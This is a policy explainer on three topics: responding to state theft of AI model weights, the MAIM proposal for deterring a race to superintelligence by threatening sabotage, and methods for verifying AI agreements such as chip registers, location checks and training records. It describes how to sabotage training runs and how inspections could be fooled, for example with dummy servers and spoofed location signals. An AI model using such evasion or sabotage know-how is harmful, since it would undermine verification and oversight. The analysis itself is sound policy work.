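No office currently has this job. The State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies would all have a say. Gekker and colleagues suggest that outside researchers start with groundwork such as finding out which responses existing law allows and how other governments would interpret them.

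Their proposal covers theft and sabotage that have already happened or that a state is considering. MAIM is a separate and far more aggressive idea, under which states would themselves threaten sabotage to stop a rival from dominating AI.

### A theft that officials can't prove in public

Suppose an American developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best model. The NSA is highly confident that a foreign intelligence service did it, because it has intercepted that service's messages. Publishing the messages would reveal the interception and end it.

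Some steps limit the damage without punishing the thieves, and the developer can take them without naming anyone. It can close the way in, look for other intruders and warn its competitors through the FBI. Because the stolen model might find flaws in American software, the developer could also give trusted defenders extra access to the same model to find and fix those flaws first.

An American official can also confront the other government privately. That government already knows what it stole, so the official doesn't have to present proof and only has to convince it that the United States knows and will act. But even a vague accusation could prompt its intelligence service to look for a leak and change how it communicates.

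Expelling diplomats who are really intelligence officers is the simplest open penalty. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a host country may expel a diplomat without giving a reason. If the United States does this, the other country will probably expel as many Americans in return, and it can later replace the officers it lost.

The Entity List and sanctions become useful if a company has received the weights. To list a company, officials need only reasonable cause to believe that it threatens national security, and they can rely on secret intelligence. American sanctions law likewise lets the government show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the company. A 2015 executive order already allows sanctions for stealing trade secrets through hacking, so the president would probably not need new powers. But secret evidence makes mistakes harder to correct, which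 is a serious drawback given the Jinhua case.

An indictment is unlikely because prosecutors would have to prove the theft beyond reasonable doubt, and they can't do that with messages the defence isn't allowed to see. They could charge someone later if investigators found independent evidence, such as a payment to an insider.

A cyberattack on the servers that hold the stolen copy would be the riskiest choice. The thief could have made other copies within minutes, so the attack might achieve nothing. International law does not clearly forbid espionage, which makes a destructive response harder to justify legally.

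The most sensible combination is probably to fix the breach, privately warn the government responsible, expel some of its intelligence officers and have sanctions ready for any company that uses the weights. Officials could also show the evidence to a few allies in confidence and ask them to impose sanctions too. But other states will learn nothing from these measures if the victim's government never links them to the theft. It could publicly confirm that it has responded to a state's theft of the weights, without saying how it knows a state was responsible.

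### Would the threat work?

A threatened penalty must be larger than the gain from theft if the thief has a chance of escaping it. Suppose stolen weights are worth $500 million to a state that is sure it can get them. The state expects the United States to identify it in 80 per cent of cases and to respond in half of those, so the chance of a penalty is 40 per cent. The penalty would then have to cost the state more than $1.25 billion for the expected loss to exceed the value of the weights.

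If the state expected a response every time it was identified, a penalty of $625 million would be enough to deter it. Better security also lowers the penalty needed. If only one attempt in four succeeded and the United States punished failed attempts too, about $313 million would be enough, even if it responded in only half the cases. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Gekker and colleagues stress that other states must believe the threat.

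Attribution is less of an obstacle to punishing a state than to convincing others that it was responsible. Gekker and colleagues say that the US government usually works out who is behind a major cyberattack, but has more difficulty proving it publicly. The National Law Review reported that China called September's advisory baseless within a day, and China would presumably also deny stealing model weights. Officials can still act on a disputed judgement, but perhaps without the allies and companies whose help makes sanctions effective. The strategy should therefore set in advance how sure officials must be before each kind of response, so that they don't lower the standard in anger.

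A harsher response may also provoke retaliation. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of the companies on the list. China responded with broad controls on exports of rare earths, which American factories need, and within weeks both governments suspended their measures. The episode may help explain why the US administration hesitated to list DeepSeek. A government that fears retaliation should choose penalties whose consequences it can tolerate, because threatening a larger penalty won't deter anyone if the government won't impose it.

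Gekker and colleagues also acknowledge that declaring which AI systems the United States will defend could show other states what is valuable and poorly protected. This seems a minor concern for model weights, because Washington has said publicly since 2024 that foreign spies threaten American AI. A detailed public list would be riskier. If it covered weights but not research methods, a rival might conclude that it could safely steal the methods. This is a good argument for keeping the declaration vague.

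The most serious objection to a written strategy is that indictments and sanctions have rarely stopped an intelligence service, and the one apparent success with China lasted a few years at most. A strategy would not change that if officials kept disagreeing in public and postponing penalties they had already approved. It could still help if it committed them to respond quickly to the cases they can influence most, such as a company that knowingly uses stolen weights and wants to sell its products abroad. Better security remains the more dependable deterrent against intelligence services.

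## Would the threat of sabotage stop a race to superintelligence?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the idea that states should threaten sabotage to stop a rival from using AI to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Superintelligence, which nobody has built, is AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

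The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds.

### Why a rival's bid is a threat either way

Hendrycks and colleagues' argument starts with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A state that began this process with a small lead might soon have a huge one. It could then put superhuman AI scientists to work on weapons, such as a missile defence good enough to make other countries' nuclear forces useless. Rivals would be at the state's mercy if it kept control of its AI, and if it lost control, the AI could be as dangerous to them as to its makers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to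 act before they find out whether the state can keep control.

Promises of good behaviour would not help much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Khoja is a researcher at Hendrycks' centre, and the two wrote the essay in September 2025 to answer critics of MAIM.

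Some of those critics doubt that any state would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that China was only about six months behind the United States, could probably steal an American model and could protect its nuclear forces well enough to strike back. Political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), also thinks nuclear powers could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

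Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a six-month lead would matter more during a recursion. If automated research ran ten times as fast as research does today and the follower had nothing like it, the lead would amount to five years of progress at the current speed. But the tenfold figure is only an assumption, and a follower that stole the leader's model could automate its own research too. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for a RAND project, expects progress to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would have to build the weapons.

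The danger of losing control of a superintelligence doesn't depend on a large gap between rivals, so even a state with a secure nuclear arsenal has reason to fear a rival's project. The rival also has reason to slow down, even if nobody threatens it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that such shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

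### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe actions that a worried state could take:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence officers find out what the rival is building and where.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training data, the weights or the training run, so that the finished model disappoints its makers.
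3. **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. **Physical attacks.** Missiles or drones hit the data centres, as Iranian drones hit Amazon's in March 2026 for other reasons.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

They think a state would seldom need to go as far as missiles. Delaney's December 2025 essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, extends the list to assassinating leading researchers and exploding nuclear weapons high above a country to destroy its electronics.

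Several measures are meant to keep this arrangement stable. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to each other, so that nobody mistakes a minor act of sabotage for the start of a war. They would improve their cyberweapons so that they could stop a project without bombing it. They would build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and would not harden them in ways that rivals could see as preparation for a bid. They would also agree on ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service, eventually with inspections.

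### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance because they have the motive and the means. This is what they mean when they call MAIM the default. They also recommend that states preserve this situation and make it safer. Someone could accept the prediction and still want the United States to escape the arrangement by hardening its data centres.

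The state of security in the AI industry supports the part of the prediction that says states could sabotage a project, but it doesn't show that they would. If the estimates of developers' defences are right, a leading cyber power could probably get into most frontier companies. The largest training runs also depend on a few enormous sites.

Delaney estimated how likely the prediction is to come true, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. He puts the chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if America alone gets superintelligence at 70 per cent. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will attack and set American AI back by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three will happen.

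These figures are one analyst's guesses. Raising each by ten percentage points gives a result of 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. Delaney's second step also requires attacks that cause a real delay, but supporters of MAIM would most like the United States to see the danger and never make the bid. He mentions this possibility but leaves it out of his calculation.

### When would a state attack?

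A simple inequality can illustrate the choice that a worried state would face. It attacks if

p × s × L > C

The state attacks when p is greater than C ÷ (s × L). Here p is the probability it assigns to the rival being close to dominance, s is the chance that sabotage works, L is the loss that successful sabotage would avert, and C is the harm the state expects from retaliation.

Suppose L is 1,000, s is 0.5 and C is 150, in arbitrary units. The state then attacks if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the rival is close.

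| The truth | The state's belief (p) | p × s × L | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is far from dominance | 0.1 | 50 | Waits |
| Rival is far from dominance | 0.4 | 200 | Attacks without need |
| Rival is close | 0.8 | 400 | Attacks |
| Rival is close | 0.2 | 100 | Misses the bid |

Even a careful state would often make such mistakes if real bids were rare. Suppose its analysts assess a rival 1,000 times, and the rival is close in 100 of those cases. The analysts raise the alarm in 80 per cent of those 100 cases, and wrongly in 10 per cent of the other 900. Of their 170 alarms, 80 are right, so p is 47 per cent after an alarm and the state attacks. It launches 90 unneeded attacks and misses 20 real bids.

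Worse intelligence can make the state passive. If the analysts catch only 60 per cent of real bids and raise false alarms in 20 per cent of the other cases, then 60 of their 240 alarms are right. After an alarm p is 25 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the state never attacks. It stops none of the 100 bids, and a rival who knew this would not be deterred. If the state thought the stakes were twice as high, with L at 2,000, the threshold would drop to 15 per cent and the state would attack after all 240 alarms, 180 of them false.

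The escalation ladder helps somewhat, because a state can respond to a weak suspicion with a minor action. With L at 1,000, a small cyberattack that works one time in five and costs 20 is worthwhile once p passes 10 per cent, while a missile strike that works three times in five and costs 300 requires p above 50 per cent. But better cyberweapons also lower the threshold, so a state that has them will act on weaker evidence.

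The model leaves out time. A state that waits may learn more or lose its last chance to act. The model also treats the rival as passive, though a rival that expected sabotage might attack first.

### Can states see a bid coming?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes four problems with monitoring a rival's AI progress. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. Progress may come in sudden jumps. The work is spread over many companies and sites. Spying to track a rival's progress looks just like spying to steal its technology, so monitoring can itself raise tensions.

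His example of a missed advance is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 although its developer had published it. He also describes the opposite mistake, in which China buys chips for a national cloud service and the United States takes this for a race to superintelligence. R1 was far from superintelligence, and a project that needed the world's largest data centres would be harder to overlook. Still, the R1 episode shows that officials can misjudge a rival even when much of the evidence is public.

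Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that states will spy on each other and fear the worst with or without MAIM, and that the proposal at least includes inspections to reduce the uncertainty. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the uncertainty, but it is less convincing as a defence of the whole proposal, because states could adopt the inspections without also preparing to attack.

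According to Delaney, influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can grow into superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China could see American data centres and still not recognise that recursive self-improvement had begun there.

### Where is the red line?

AI research has no equivalent of a nuclear missile launch, a single event that everyone recognises. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps that are each too small to provoke a response.

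Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion, in which AI systems design the next generation without people, is a red line. They say disruption is clearly justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in another country is doing this. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure. Nobody has taken down the American power grid, even though the exact threshold is unknown.

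The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a blackout is hard to miss and only the response to it is ambiguous. With AI research, a rival state may not know whether the red line has been crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish full automation from today's AI-assisted research, but a company's research could become fully automated over months as its staff check less of the work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages of this process have arguably begun, because developers already rely so much on AI to write their code. Full automation is a poor trigger for an attack because a company can reach it gradually and inside its own buildings.

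There may also be little time to act after the line is crossed. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that deterrence requires a line that others can detect being crossed in time to intervene. A recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give it months to years, and that states could agree on an earlier line if this proves too optimistic. But an earlier line would forbid more ordinary research. A limit on the size of training runs, for instance, would be easier to check than a ban on recursion, but would also rule out many harmless models.

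### What if sabotage only buys time?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether MAIM can deter anyone, because a state can repair a data centre and restart a training run. They argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so a state under threat may carry on and hope that the attack fails.

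Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that won't give up the race. That state would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow its research. Rivals could push it towards safer methods by tying their threats to the most dangerous ones, above all recursion. A state that kept going despite several warnings would also reveal its intentions.

This reply partly changes the aim, from preventing a race to slowing it down and learning more about the rival. That could still be very useful. If the follower is about half a year behind, sabotage that delays the leader by six months removes most of the lead. A delay also gives both sides time to negotiate. But if the follower used that time to overtake the leader, it would become the next target, and its rival would have a new grievance. A pause would therefore last only if both states slowed down.

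### Compute that saboteurs cannot reach

Sabotage would be less likely to work if a state spread its training over many sites or moved it underground. In the illustration above, cutting s from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the threshold to 150 per cent. No belief can exceed 100 per cent, so a rival would never attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider this unlikely in the near term. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily. The supply of the best chips is fragile, and a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer that stopped to protect itself would also fall behind its competitors.

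These are good reasons to think that frontier projects are vulnerable now. They are weaker evidence about the future, particularly since Iran's strikes have led the United Arab Emirates to consider underground halls and dispersed sites. Mazarr argues that scale is already a problem, because neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But hitting a few sites may be enough to stop one training run, though not to stop a country from starting another elsewhere.

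Better protection could also make the arrangement more dangerous. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if developers kept out spies and resisted cyberattacks, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would leave "a dangerously unstable situation". A state that relies on sabotage therefore has an interest in weak security, including its own. Delaney likewise concludes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want developers to reach security level 5, the top of RAND's scale. But weak security would also make it easier for spies to steal models.

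One reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested threatening anyone who tried to build a large underground data centre. This would make the red line clearer, because satellites can spot excavation much more easily than recursive self-improvement. But carrying out the threat would mean bombing a building site years before it held any dangerous AI.

### The risk of war

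The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an attack on either country's data centres could lead to a much larger war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. In the illustration, if C rises from 150 to 600, it exceeds s × L, and the state won't attack even if it is certain that its rival is close.

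Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics confuse self-defence with aggression. In their view, a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, so sabotage can be a proportionate response. They expect norms to change as governments grasp the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Without some structure, they argue, states that feel cornered would act earlier and with less warning. Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer a preventive war if it could neither steal the best models nor disrupt them.

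Their reply doesn't remove the difficulty, because the other government has to share their view of what counts as aggression. They cite an ambiguous American threat as proof that deterrence can work, but that threat would presumably also cover a cyberattack on American data centres. Their example of successful preemption is the American effort against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China is a closer precedent, and there preemption didn't happen. American officials considered attacking its nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so before it tested its first bomb in 1964.

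Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They make an exception for a case where the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again rather than accept a decisive disadvantage. Rendall and colleagues worry particularly about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. It would be an obvious first target for a state that wanted to cut off a rival's supply, and the dispute over the island could lead to war even without AI.

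### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM clearly lacks four of them. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time to respond and easy to attribute, and both sides share an understanding of how deterrence works. They find it doubtful that MAIM has the other three: the victim's weapons survive an attack, a counterattack is very likely to succeed, and the weapons stay under control.

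Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM shouldn't be judged by the standards of nuclear deterrence, because it relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than on retaliating after an attack. A saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive a nuclear strike, and the fear of sabotage can discourage a developer even if nobody learns who was responsible.

They are right that several items on the list don't apply. But the difference removes the main reason nuclear deterrence was fairly stable. A state that was sure it could strike back after a nuclear attack could wait out a false alarm, but a state that has to stop a project before it succeeds may act too late if it waits. Mazarr therefore says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War arrangement. He and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes a possible spiral in which each side expects the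 other to strike first and so has a reason to strike even earlier.

Attribution matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge, because they also want early sabotage to act as a warning. A developer whose training run fails may blame faulty hardware. Even if it suspects sabotage, it can't tell which of its projects provoked the attack, or whom to negotiate with, until someone claims responsibility. A private message could solve this, but the saboteur would lose the deniability that made the lower rungs of the ladder relatively safe.

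### Retaliation, resilience or a halt

Wildeford and Delaney describe nearly the opposite policy, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, conceal their progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation against any sabotage. This would preserve the chance of an American victory. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good communication. It would also confirm China's worst fears about American intentions.

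Mazarr proposes a less threatening approach, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also watch the other closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its infrastructure and society against AI-enabled attacks. A related RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends a more resilient AI industry and better defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

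Resilience is useful whether superintelligence arrives suddenly, gradually or never. However, Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China does the same, both countries will know less about each other. Mazarr also calls for better methods of controlling AI, but his approach otherwise does little about the danger that a developer loses control of its own system.

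*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that governments agree to halt dangerous AI development while keeping today's safe applications. Such an agreement would directly address the danger of losing control of AI and would replace guesses about a rival's intentions with agreed rules. It would also require much more trust, or much better verification, than the two governments now have.

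Hendrycks and Khoja see less conflict between threats and agreements. They argue that wary states would accept inspections only under pressure, and that a treaty needs a way to stop states that cheat. The second point is probably their best argument, since a halt without enforcement would reward whoever broke it. But enforcement after a proven violation is much easier to justify than a unilateral attack based on suspicion.

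### What would settle the dispute?

Much depends on how fast automated research improves AI and whether the leader pulls away. If followers stay a few months behind and can still catch up, sabotage would prevent only a small loss, and few states would risk a war over that. If the gap widens quickly, the motive for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe becomes much stronger. Developers' records of how much research their models do unaided would be the most useful evidence, if outsiders could check them.

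Governments could also compare their past estimates with what developers had built at the time, to test whether intelligence services can tell when a rival is close to superintelligence. They could run exercises on their own data centres to study how long sabotage would set back a project that expects it. The results would probably be secret, so the public debate would still rely on estimates like Delaney's.

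Leaders' beliefs matter at least as much as the technical facts. Mazarr writes that neither government seems to think in MAIM's terms so far. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. The reports also suggest that these experts do not see a severe disadvantage approaching. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. These are Western readings of Chinese thinking, and they could be wrong or become outdated. If they are right, China has little reason for now to sabotage American projects, and American threats might start the race they were meant to prevent.

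No government appears to have adopted MAIM as policy by early December 2026, though the Center for AI Safety has published an endorsement urging policymakers to put it into action. The US government's public position is closer to the race that MAIM is supposed to deter. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The US or a rival may have secret plans to sabotage the other's AI projects, since preparing such operations is part of the job of intelligence services and military hackers, but those plans can't deter a country that doesn't know about them.

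## How could one state check what another does with AI?

Verification means checking that another party is keeping a rule or agreement about AI. A halt to dangerous AI development, or any milder limit, would depend on it. The United States and China have begun talks on AI but have no agreement to verify. Most verification methods so far come from research papers or the enforcement of American export controls.

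*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, divides verification into two tasks. The inspecting state must check that what the other state declares about its AI computing is true and that the declared computing follows the rules. It must also check that the other state has left nothing out, such as a hidden data centre or secret work on declared chips.

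### What an inspector can and can't establish

Large-scale computing is the easiest to check, because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips for months. An inspector could in principle establish where the chips are, how much compute a training run used and what a data centre is running. Checking whether a developer protects its model weights is harder but partly possible. An inspector could use the chips to confirm that the weights stay encrypted outside approved hardware, and the developer's employees could reveal whether it follows its own security rules.

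Intent is much harder to verify. Training a model to find software flaws looks the same from outside whether its owner wants to fix them or use them in an attack. Inspectors could test the finished model, but they would learn only what it can do. Inspectors also can't measure algorithmic progress by counting chips.

Small or scattered projects are the other big gap in verification. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that people can train small models and run copies of large ones on ordinary graphics cards. Policing that would mean monitoring personal computers, which Shavit considers unacceptable.

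| Method | What it can show | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spying and satellite images | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Chip register | Who should have which chips | Proposal; export records cover part of it |
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips are really there | In use for export controls |
| Signal-delay checks | Roughly where a chip is | Prototype, entering commercial use |
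| Records made by the chips | Which models they trained | Proposal |
| Partial re-running of training | Whether declared training is genuine | Early research |
| Power sensors | Whether chips do undeclared work | Laboratory experiments |
| Monitored network links | Whether data traffic fits the declared work | Proposal |
| Sealed supervisor modules | Whether each chip keeps the rules | Proposal |
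| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | In use in other fields |

### Finding the data centres

Intelligence agencies can look for data centres without anyone's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the cooling equipment usually reveals the building on satellite images. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

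In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records can also help, because data centres use power steadily day and night. However, smelters and cryptocurrency mines do the same, and the inspecting state would need the local power company's cooperation.

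A state can make a data centre even harder to detect, for example by building it underground or inside a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. Human sources and intercepted messages may reveal what satellites miss. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

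### Counting chips and checking where they are

A chip register would list each advanced AI chip by serial number, owner and location. New chips are fairly easy to register because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory they need. An agreement with China would also have to cover Chinese chip factories.

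Chips already in use are harder to trace. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that governments could trace all but about a million of the rest.

Inspectors can visit a site and compare serial numbers with the register, but a determined cheat may prepare for the visit. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a 2026 American indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men sent the real servers to China, filled the site with dummies carrying copied serial-number labels, and had one of their number pose as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment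 works, ideally by having a chip identify itself with its built-in secret key.

One proposal is to ask chip owners to send randomly selected chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. The disruption should be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. However, embassies would need secure storage and staff who could spot fakes.

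Signal-delay checks can limit where a chip could be without anyone visiting it. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random question, and the chip signs its answer with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip must be within about 100 × t kilometres of the server. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometres and can't be in China.

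The owner can delay the chip's answer but can't make it travel faster than light. But ordinary internet traffic takes detours, so a practical system has to allow extra time. A smuggler with a direct fibre link could use that allowance to make a distant chip look closer. He could also take over the trusted server or extract the chip's key. More servers and stricter time limits would make cheating harder. The method only works when chips are switched on and connected, so it can't track them in transit or in a warehouse.

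Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. They believe the method could be ready in about a year. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years and noted the method's low precision. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported that researchers had already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Low precision matters little for identifying which country a chip is in, but a treaty inspector would want to know which building.

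### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring some form of location check by law. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of exported advanced AI chips or to monitor stocks of them, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported.

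A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November the act was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not passed this one by early December, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

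The act may not require new chip features. The version that senators introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 required chips to have location verification within 180 days. A later draft amendment, filed with the House Rules Committee, would also have accepted regular audits or certificates from American companies. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the bill allows inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip. Sworn statements would be the easiest for a smuggler to fake.

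Nvidia at first resisted such measures but has since partly adopted them. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that its chips had no "kill switches" or backdoors and shouldn't have them, because hackers would exploit them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill as untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could comply, but they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

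On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies what chips they have and where. Days later, its chief executive faced questions in Congress about smuggled chips. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is only about half a per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

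The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would make American chips less secure. Any extra software can contain flaws, but a chip that only has to prove its identity gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that accepts a command to shut down. The Chip Security Act would locate chips without disabling them. Foster's next proposal would go further by making advanced chips check for a valid licence before they connect.

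China objected to location tracking on security grounds before the bill got this far. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no proof.

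The worry is reasonable even without proof, because a government that depends on a foreign company's software updates can't be sure that a future update won't add a way to shut its chips down. The act would also help Washington find exported chips without giving Beijing any information about data centres in the United States. China would have little reason to accept location checks in a treaty unless it could also run them on chips there.

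### Records from the chips

Even a complete register doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. Shavit's solution is to have the chips keep records that the developer can't quietly change:

1. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average, the chip's built-in software pauses its work and saves the part of the model's weights in its memory to the developer's own storage.
2. The chip also makes a cryptographic fingerprint of those weights. It locks this away or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
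3. The developer keeps a training transcript, with the data, the settings and copies of the unfinished model.
4. Inspectors select chips at random and look for signs of tampering. They then ask the developer for the transcript that explains each fingerprint.
5. Computers that both sides trust repeat parts of the training to see whether the transcript really produces those weights.

Inspectors can save a great deal of computing by repeating only parts of the training run. Suppose a developer divides its transcript into 1,000 equal stretches and fakes 50 of them to hide forbidden training data. If inspectors repeat 60 stretches chosen at random, they will have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one fake. If the developer faked only ten, the chance would fall to about 46 per cent.

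Repeating 60 stretches still uses 6 per cent of the original computing. For a run of 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), 1,000 trusted chips would need almost six months to repeat them, at the speed assumed in the example below. The repeated training also won't match the original exactly, because tiny differences in how chips calculate accumulate. Inspectors must allow for some error, and a clever cheat may be able to make a fake that stays within that margin.

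No government uses Shavit's system. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and chipmakers would have to write the recording software. The chip would also need to recognise which part of its memory holds a model's weights. Shavit would exempt some chips from keeping these records until someone finds a reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

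### How many chips would inspectors need to check?

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a developer secretly does one of 10²⁶ in 100 days. Each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and 100 days are 8.64 million seconds. The developer therefore needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

The run draws roughly 40 MW at nearly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. It would draw 29 MW at Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 kilowatt per chip. Either way, a satellite should be able to find the site if all the chips are in one place and nobody has hidden them.

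Now suppose these chips are among one million that the country has declared, and inspectors choose n of them at random. If k of the N declared chips took part, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

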